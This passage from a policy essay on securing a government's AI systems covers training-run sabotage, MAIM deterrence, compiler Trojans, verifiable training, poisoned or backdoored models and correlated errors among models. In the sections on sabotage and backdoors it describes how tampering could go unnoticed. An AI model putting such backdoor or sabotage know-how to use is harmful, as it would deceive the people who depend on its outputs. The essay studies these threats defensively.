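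A second company, Symantec, confirmed in *Fast16* two of the programs that the fast16 malware targeted, and found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives. Symantec concluded that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the target was Iran, though he can't rule out North Korea or Syria. A leaked tool from the US National Security Agency included an instruction to its operators to leave fast16 alone if they came across it, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it.

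SentinelOne says that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but Zetter thinks the two were part of the same campaign. They disagree mostly about which date to use for Stuxnet. The public learned of it in 2010, but its makers were preparing it by late 2005 and had it installed in Iran in 2007.

Nobody has established what fast16 achieved. According to Zetter, the false results made engineers think a working design had failed. Symantec is less certain, and says that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. Its analysts found that the attackers had added support for an older version of the engineers' software after adding support for a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the older version to try to escape the errors, and the attackers may have followed them.

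Training an AI model is also a long calculation, and a saboteur could try to spoil it in the same way. If a quarter of the updates to the weights did no good, a 90-day training run would take 120 days to reach the same result. The developer might blame its own choices, or a faulty chip that corrupts data without reporting an error. Repeating part of the run on a second set of machines would help only if they were on a separate network and had separately installed software.

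But an AI developer has an advantage over the engineers that fast16 deceived, who probably could not test a real explosion and had only the simulation to go by. A developer can test the model itself every day during training and compare it with smaller models trained elsewhere. These checks would quickly reveal heavy sabotage, and although lighter sabotage might take longer to detect, it would also cause less delay.

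Discovering sabotage can do further damage. After Stuxnet was discovered, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever their equipment failed, and Zetter thinks the news about fast16 will have a similar effect. An AI developer that found one altered calculation might have to recheck months of work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that this weakness could deter states from making aggressive attempts to build superintelligence and dominate the others. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would hold back because it would know that its rivals would sabotage such an attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former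 chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

The argument needs four premises:

1. A state would find a rival's attempt to build superintelligence intolerable.
2. It could see the attempt in time.
3. It could stop the attempt by sabotage.
4. The rival would believe that it was willing to do so.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in retaliation. A state under nuclear attack can wait until it knows what has happened before it responds. MAIM relies on prevention, so a state has to act on a forecast, before its rival succeeds. If it waited for certainty, its rival might by then be able to defeat any attack.

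Suppose an attempt takes 12 months from the first visible sign to success, and a rival needs four months to be sure of what it has seen and three to prepare the sabotage. The rival then has five months to spare. If AI systems shorten the attempt to six months by speeding up the research, the rival is a month too late.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one way more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage could protect the state that carries it out. Destroying an attacker's cities would not bring back the victim's own, so strategists have long asked whether a government would really retaliate.

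Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but that keeping it stable would take work. They suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The theory is therefore partly a description and partly a proposal, and evidence that today's arrangement is unstable counts mainly against the description.

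### Would a rival find it intolerable?

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a rival would feel threatened. If the attempt succeeded, one state could gain enough power to impose its will on all the others. If it failed because the developers lost control of their AI, every state would be in danger.

They support this with cases from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that people will consider drastic action against a rising rival, but the United States did neither. It came to accept both countries as nuclear powers after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China tested one in 1964.

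States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker rivals. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and both Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites. These cases suggest that whether a government tolerates a rival's programme depends on how the rival could retaliate as well as on the size of the threat. This is a problem for a theory about the United States and China, which could both respond with nuclear weapons.

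Superintelligence may seem more threatening than a first atomic bomb, because it might remove a rival's ability to retaliate. But no government has seen it, and leaders who doubt it is close will be reluctant to risk a war over it.

### Seeing the attempt in time

Satellites can find a large AI data centre because it covers a wide area and uses as much electricity as a city. But they can't easily show what its chips are doing, since a site that trains a new model may look much like one that answers customers' questions. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that monitoring a rival's progress would be harder than MAIM assumes. If an important advance came from a better training method, counting chips and power lines might not reveal it.

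Wrongly flagging a data centre would matter as much as missing one. Suppose a rival has ten large data centres and is attempting superintelligence in one. An intelligence service flags the right one 90 percent of the time, but also flags each of the others 10 percent of the time. On average it would flag 0.9 sites correctly and 0.9 wrongly, so half of its targets would be mistakes.

It also isn't clear what the spies should be looking for. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially concerned about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Companies already use AI to write much of their code, and its share of the work can grow a little every month, so the start of an attempt at recursion is much harder to recognise than a nuclear test.

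In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that vague red lines don't make deterrence impossible and that rivals can clarify them over time by communicating. Nuclear powers have lived with some ambiguity, but it is more dangerous under MAIM because a state could cross a vague line without noticing and be attacked for it. Inspections would help, though they would also give a rival better information about where to strike.

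### Stopping it for long enough

The Gulf strikes support the claim that a data centre is easy to damage, but stopping a national AI programme is harder. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, a US research organisation, doubt that a state could count on disabling a rival's programme. A developer can spread its training over several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre. Destroying one of five equal sites would leave 80 percent of a programme's capacity. However, chips exchange data more slowly over long distances, and the sites may still depend on one electricity grid or one chip supplier.

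A state could also put its data centres underground. The UAE is considering this, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A bunker would protect the chips from drones, but they would still depend on transformers and cooling equipment on the surface, which an attacker could hit. Digging would also take years, and a rival could see the work and strike before it was finished.

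Sabotage can delay a project, but the attacker may have to repeat it to prolong the delay. If each successful attack delays the project by six months and has an 80 percent chance of working, a two-year delay requires four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The chance of success might fall with each attempt, as the defender repairs the weakness that the last one exposed. Most attacks would also leave the model weights and the researchers' knowledge intact.

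Iran's nuclear programme is the closest thing to a long trial of this strategy. Over two decades its opponents corrupted its calculations, wrecked its centrifuges and bombed its sites. Zetter concludes that the bombing has not completely eliminated the programme. Sabotage probably delayed it, and Iran had not built a bomb by the time of the 2026 war. But Iran kept enriching uranium long after it knew about Stuxnet, so the threat of more sabotage did not persuade it to stop. An AI programme with more money and more sites would be harder to hold back, although a rival that only wanted to catch up might not need to delay it as long.

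### Making the threat believable

The least risky forms of sabotage for a state are poor deterrents. Covert sabotage works while the rival blames bad luck, but a rival can't be deterred by an ability it doesn't know about. If the saboteur proves what it can do, the rival fixes the weakness. The saboteur could announce that it has such tools without describing them, but the rival might not believe it or might think it had already fixed the weakness.

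It is clear who launched a missile, and the rival can't quickly protect its data centres from one. But the rival may not believe that China would bomb a data centre in Texas, or that the United States would bomb one in Inner Mongolia, when the other side could answer with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Better computer security could therefore make MAIM more dangerous by removing the milder options.

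Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of conflict comes from the pursuit of superintelligence itself. They argue that a state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written a theory about it, so it is better to agree on rules in advance. This is a good argument for talks and for keeping data centres away from cities, but a less convincing defence of threatening sabotage. A government that has prepared and promised to strike can start a war over a false alarm, because it has less time to discover its mistake than a government with no such plans.

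The value of threatening sabotage depends on the alternatives. If the leading states would otherwise race without restraint, even an unreliable threat might slow them down. If they could agree to limits and check each other's compliance, they would hold the threat in reserve in case one of them cheated, and its weaknesses would matter much less.

### What the Gulf strikes add

Since the start of 2026, Iran and the United States have between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including one in Iran that the United States hit in response to Iran's strikes. A critic can therefore no longer say that nobody would bomb a large company's data centre. The attacks also make the third premise somewhat stronger, because cheap drones did damage that AWS had not repaired six months later.

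The strikes provide much less evidence about the other three premises. CNN describes Iran's strategy as answering military strength with economic pain, and Iran's stated reason for the July attack was Amazon's work for the US military. It was not trying to stop anybody from building superintelligence. It also needed no special intelligence, since it could choose from well-known commercial sites. And it struck during a war that had already begun, so the attacks don't show whether a state would do the same in peacetime, when a strike might start a war.

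Iran's public threats don't seem to have changed its opponents' behaviour much. Iran published its list of targets months before it struck Bahrain again in July, and the Gulf states remain committed to AI. A few cases in the Gulf where attacks followed threats can't settle whether such threats work, partly because successful deterrence leaves nothing to report.

The strikes may have discouraged investors more than governments. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients are hesitant to build in the region and that some insurers won't take on certain risks. If that continues, the threat of attack will influence where companies put their data centres. An American company that decided against the Gulf could build in the United States instead, which would not slow its AI research but would leave the Gulf states with less computing power of their own.

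### Why a dependent state gets no protection

Under MAIM, vulnerability restrains a leading state because that state can avoid an attack by changing its own behaviour. Bahrain became a target in a war between other countries because it hosts an American military base and an American cloud company. It wasn't trying to build superintelligence, so it couldn't have prevented the strikes by giving up such a project.

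According to Egypt Independent, Bahrain and five other Gulf states have together promised over $2 trillion for AI projects with the United States, on terms that require them to give up equivalent Chinese technology. The deals gave them access to American companies and chips, but also made their data centres a way for Iran to hurt the United States.

The arrangement also requires each side to be able to threaten the other's AI projects. The United States and China could both do this, but a small state that rents its computing power usually cannot, and must hope that an ally will respond for it. The United States did hit an Iranian data centre in retaliation, but it chose the timing and the target, and the strike did not restore the data lost in Bahrain.

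Losing two data centres does more harm to a state that has few of them. A leading state with 40 large data centres would still have 95 percent of them. A state that runs its public services from only two would lose both, and would then have to buy replacement chips abroad, perhaps in competition with the leading state.

The foreign ministry's security therefore now depends partly on who else uses its data centre. A site that also serves a foreign military may be a lawful target in a war that the ministry's country has no part in. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that data centres are not labelled to show whether they hold military data, and one building can serve both soldiers and businesses.

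A server in the ministry's own guarded room would be separate from the other tenants and harder to tamper with, but it would also put the whole system in one place. Fences and guards would not stop a drone. If the room burned, the contractor could download the original model again within a day, but the fine-tuned weights and the store of old diplomatic cables would be lost unless the ministry had copies in another city or, preferably, another country.

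## Relying on parts that cannot be fully checked

Before loading its model, the ministry can scan it for backdoors, check its hash and request an attestation report from the server. But other people wrote the scanner and the program that compares the hashes, and both run on a chip the ministry didn't make. A supplier who can corrupt the model might also be able to corrupt the tools that check it.

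### A Trojan horse that disappears from the source code

The best-known version of this problem comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system (Thompson, 1984). It described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run.

Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration. He therefore added a second alteration, which inserted both whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the compiler's source code, and the clean source code would still produce a corrupted compiler, which would produce a corrupted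 login program.

He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The attack could also hide lower down, in the microcode that controls a processor, where he thought it would be almost impossible to detect. Even a ministry that wrote its own compiler would need somebody else's processor to run it. Every check depends on something that also needs checking. In a mailing-list message, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) observed that this chain could continue forever, and that at some point people take something on "blind faith".

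AI agents that rewrite their own code raise the same problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested an attack meant to contaminate such agents by poisoning the benchmarks they use to improve themselves. The attack worked only with some vulnerabilities, benchmarks and models, and its success depended partly on things the attacker couldn't control.

### Compiling twice

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a partial answer for compilers, a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose the ministry has compiler A's source code, an executable of A that it doesn't trust, and the second compiler, B.

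1. It compiles A's source code with B. The result contains different instructions from the untrusted executable, because B generates code in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. It uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. It compares the second result with the untrusted executable, bit by bit.

If the supplier honestly built A by compiling its source code with A itself, the two files should be identical, because two compilers that follow the same source code should produce the same output. If the untrusted executable contains a Trojan like Thompson's, the ministry's version will lack it and the files will differ. The test requires A to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

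Compiler B can be slow or even malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this particular test. The ministry can choose B after the supplier has delivered A, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the ministry might choose. The regress remains, but it is much harder to exploit.

A compiler that passes the test matches its source code, but that code could still be malicious, so someone has to read it. The test is also weaker if the compilers are related. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a safe starting point for building other software, rebuilt it on three operating systems and got identical files. Wheeler thinks this increased confidence only slightly, because all three systems used versions of the same compiler and shared other components.

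### Why the test doesn't work on a trained model

A model's equivalent of source code is its training data and exact training procedure. Even a ministry that had both would struggle to reproduce the weights, because different types of chip add numbers in different orders and round the results as they go. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Over a long training run, such differences accumulate until the reproduced weights no longer match the originals.

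Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, dealt with rounding differences between chips by having the trainer record how it rounded certain results, so that an auditor with a different chip could round the same way. Both sides also store hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the halfway point, then keep halving the section in which the disagreement began. With 1,000 stored hashes, about ten comparisons find where the runs diverged. The researchers got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

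*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a larger model, released with its data and software, whose training steps anyone can reproduce exactly on different hardware. Because repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, many auditors check separate steps. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact replay is hard when developers have optimised training for speed, and that cryptographic proofs of correct training still take too much computation for routine use on large models. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor check steps during training, which requires the developer's cooperation.

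*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for evidence of which data produced a set of weights. A perfect replay of the training would provide that evidence and expose a developer who secretly added poisoned examples. But if the declared data already contained the poison, the replay would reproduce the backdoor exactly, and nobody can read that much data to look for the poisoned examples.

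The ministry also can't use a second model in place of the second compiler. Two honest developers who trained on similar data would get different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. The ministry can only compare the models' answers.

### Assurance and resilience

All these tests provide assurance, which is evidence that a part is sound. Resilience means keeping the harm small if the part is unsound.

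Resilience protects availability better than assurance does. Even a perfectly verified chip is no use if a drone destroys it, but a reserve can take over. A reserve isn't enough to protect integrity, because manipulation gives no sign that the ministry should switch to it. The ministry therefore needs assurance too. Because models can't be fully checked, it also needs safeguards that work even when nobody suspects manipulation, such as having a translator read the original report before any irreversible decision and comparing the output of several models on every important report.

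### Three models and a vote

Two honest summaries rarely match word for word, so the ministry would have to ask its models a narrow question, such as whether a report contains a threat, and accept the majority's answer. Suppose there are three models, each with a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and that compromised models all give the attacker's answer. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two are compromised is

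3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

Now suppose that half of each model's risk comes from one shared source, which has a 5 percent chance of compromising all three. Each model also has a separate risk of about 5.3 percent, which keeps its total at 10 percent. If the shared source is sound, the chance that two or more models are compromised separately is about 0.8 percent. The vote's total risk is then

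0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8 percent

This is a common-cause failure, and adding more models hardly helps. With five models, the risk would fall to 0.9 percent if they were independent, but only to 5.1 percent with the shared source, and no number of models could bring it below 5 percent.

The ministry could instead call a translator whenever any of the three models disagreed. An attacker would then need to control all three. The chance of that is 0.1 percent if the models are independent, but still 5 percent with the shared source. Models that haven't been tampered with also disagree, and if they did so on 5 percent of 2,000 daily reports, translators would have 100 extra reports to read each day.

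Using several models also increases the risk to confidentiality. The chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 27 percent, and if separate companies host them, any of those companies could leak a report.

### What supposedly separate models share

Three models from three companies may share the same weaknesses. Text that an attacker plants on a web page can reach every developer that copies the page, though one developer's filters might remove it while another's let it through. Altered firmware could affect every model on the same server. If the ministry connects to all three models through one package, such as LiteLLM, malicious code in that package could change all their answers. A false article in a document store that all three use could cause them all to give wrong answers.

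Nobody has measured how much of the risk of tampering is shared between models, but researchers have studied shared ordinary errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The three best models on the market may therefore be a poor choice for a vote among models.

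One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A buyer who chose both for diversity might have gained almost none.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But these figures overstate how alike the models are, because each error depends partly on the event's outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information.

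Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one studies. The same objection applies to the figure of one third. Suppose 70 percent of mistaken models choose one especially tempting wrong answer, and 15 percent choose each of the other two. Two independent models would then give the same answer on 53.5 percent of the questions they both got wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not far below the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found.

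The cause of a shared everyday mistake hardly matters to the ministry, because two models that make the same error outvote the third. The cause matters a great deal for tampering, however. Two models with no common supplier may give the same plausible wrong answer, while models that rarely make the same errors may run on the same altered chip. The ministry should therefore trace what each model was built from and runs on, as well as compare the models' answers.

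### Inventories and official guidance

To do that, the ministry needs provenance records, which show where data, software and hardware came from and who changed them. For software, the usual record is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program and their versions. Some suppliers are extending the idea to AI systems by listing the base model and the datasets. When news of the malicious LiteLLM versions broke, an organisation with a complete list could have checked in minutes whether it used one. But nobody could have identified those versions from the list beforehand, because a malicious version looks the same as any other entry until somebody discovers what it does.

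*AI Data Security* (2025) gives detailed advice on keeping records of data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They recommend a signed ledger that people can add entries to but not remove them from. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the change, and training should stop if the database's certificate fails a check. The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring data and model suppliers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data.

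If the entries are honest and the keys are secure, such records show whose key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that it was harmless when it was signed. A supplier could honestly certify that it knew of no compromised data while its corpus contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had found. The agencies acknowledge that filtering malicious material out of web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor".

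Some of their other advice looks weaker in light of later research. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did little to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger. They also suggest trusting web material only if it appears on many sites. That would stop an attacker with one expired domain, but not the Pravda network, which has about 150 sites carrying the same claims. They also say that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a slow one from an ordinary shift in its inputs, but a backdoor may not change performance at all until someone uses its trigger.

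### What each strategy protects

A state can also reduce its exposure by changing whom it buys from, what it keeps in reserve and how much it lets its AI systems decide.

| Strategy | Main cost | Helps against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | Tens of billions of dollars and many years for advanced chips, but far less for fine-tuning and software | Foreign cut-offs and tampering abroad | Disloyal staff, poisoned web data and attacks on domestic sites |
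| Trusted allies | Diplomatic commitments and sometimes higher prices | Cut-offs by rivals | A dispute with an ally, or a war that reaches several of them |
| Stockpiles | Money spent on chips that become outdated | Shortages and embargoes | Tampering already present in the stored parts |
| Backup computing abroad | Rent, and an agreement with the host country | Physical attacks and power cuts at home | Any backdoor in the model, which the backup will also contain |
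| Manual fallback | Salaries and regular practice | Any disruption, and manipulation that somebody has noticed | People can handle only a small share of the work |
| Limits on use | Slower decisions | Manipulation that nobody has noticed | Decisions that the limits don't cover |

If the government needs 1,000 accelerators and 9 percent fail each year, it would need about 270 spares to get through a three-year embargo. At an assumed $30,000 each, the spares would cost $8.1 million. A downloaded model is much cheaper to stockpile, since a copy needs only a disk.

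Estonia offers a precedent for backup computing abroad. It keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. A backup for the translation system would also need accelerators, preferably from a different cloud company so that one supplier couldn't shut down both sites.

If a translator can summarise ten reports a day, 20 translators could cover 200 of the ministry's 2,000. The ministry would have to decide in advance which reports to summarise first. In normal times, the translators could stay in practice by translating a random sample of reports, which would also let the ministry check the model regularly.

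Limits on use are probably the cheapest protection against manipulation, because they work whether the cause is a poisoned document, a false web page or an altered chip. But they work only if officials follow them, and officials under pressure may not wait for a translator.

### Allies and Pax Silica

The most ambitious attempt to rely on allies is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel launched it in December 2025 to reduce "coercive dependencies", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

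On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed a further declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They said that resilience comes from "diversified and trusted supply chains" and resolved to set up working groups, including one on security and resilience. Wheeler distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy". A supplier is trusted if someone relies on it, but trustworthy only if evidence justifies that reliance. A government's being an ally is some evidence that it won't cut off supplies, but little evidence of whether a chip from its factories contains a Trojan.

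The case for Pax Silica is that each partner can contribute what it does best. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that no country can secure the whole supply chain alone, "not even the United States".

But the declaration doesn't appear to be binding in the way a treaty is, and Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, takes part without having signed it, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The partners also can't quickly replace China's refineries. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Membership doesn't protect against drones either. Iranian attacks had already stopped helium production in Qatar and damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates when the two countries signed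 the November declaration.

### Making everything at home or buying from many countries

Brackett describes a difficult choice between global supply, which offers redundancy, and domestic supply, which offers control and visibility. The case for self-sufficiency is that no foreign government can stop a delivery. Self-sufficiency also makes parts easier to check, because a state can send inspectors into its own chip factories and require a developer to keep its training records, while a foreign supplier may refuse both.

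Supporters of diversified trade reply that even the United States and China cannot be completely self-sufficient, and that a domestic industry can have chokepoints of its own. If a small country relies on a single domestic chip plant and it burns down, the country loses its supply, while a buyer with several foreign suppliers can lose one and still buy from the others.

The choice between one domestic supplier and two foreign ones depends largely on how independent the foreign suppliers are of each other. Suppose the domestic supplier has a 2 percent chance of a long interruption in a given year, and each foreign supplier has a 5 percent chance. If the foreign suppliers' interruptions are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25 percent. Buying from them is then safer, unless the chance of a war or embargo that stops both at once is above about 1.75 percent. These figures are invented,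 and they leave out cost, which usually favours trade.

Close cooperation among allies can raise that shared risk. The November declaration also reaffirms the participants' cooperation in enforcing their controls on sensitive technologies. This makes the controls harder for a rival to get round, but a state that fell out with Washington might lose its Japanese and South Korean suppliers too. Two suppliers may also depend on the same company. Nvidia and AMD, for example, sell competing accelerators, but TSMC makes both.

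Few states could make their own advanced AI chips at an acceptable price, so their realistic options are to buy them from several suppliers and keep a stockpile. Self-sufficiency is much more affordable for the parts specific to a government's own work. A ministry that uses a model for translation, for example, can fine-tune a downloaded model on its own premises, maintain its own document store, write its own tests, and keep employing people who read the languages the model translates.
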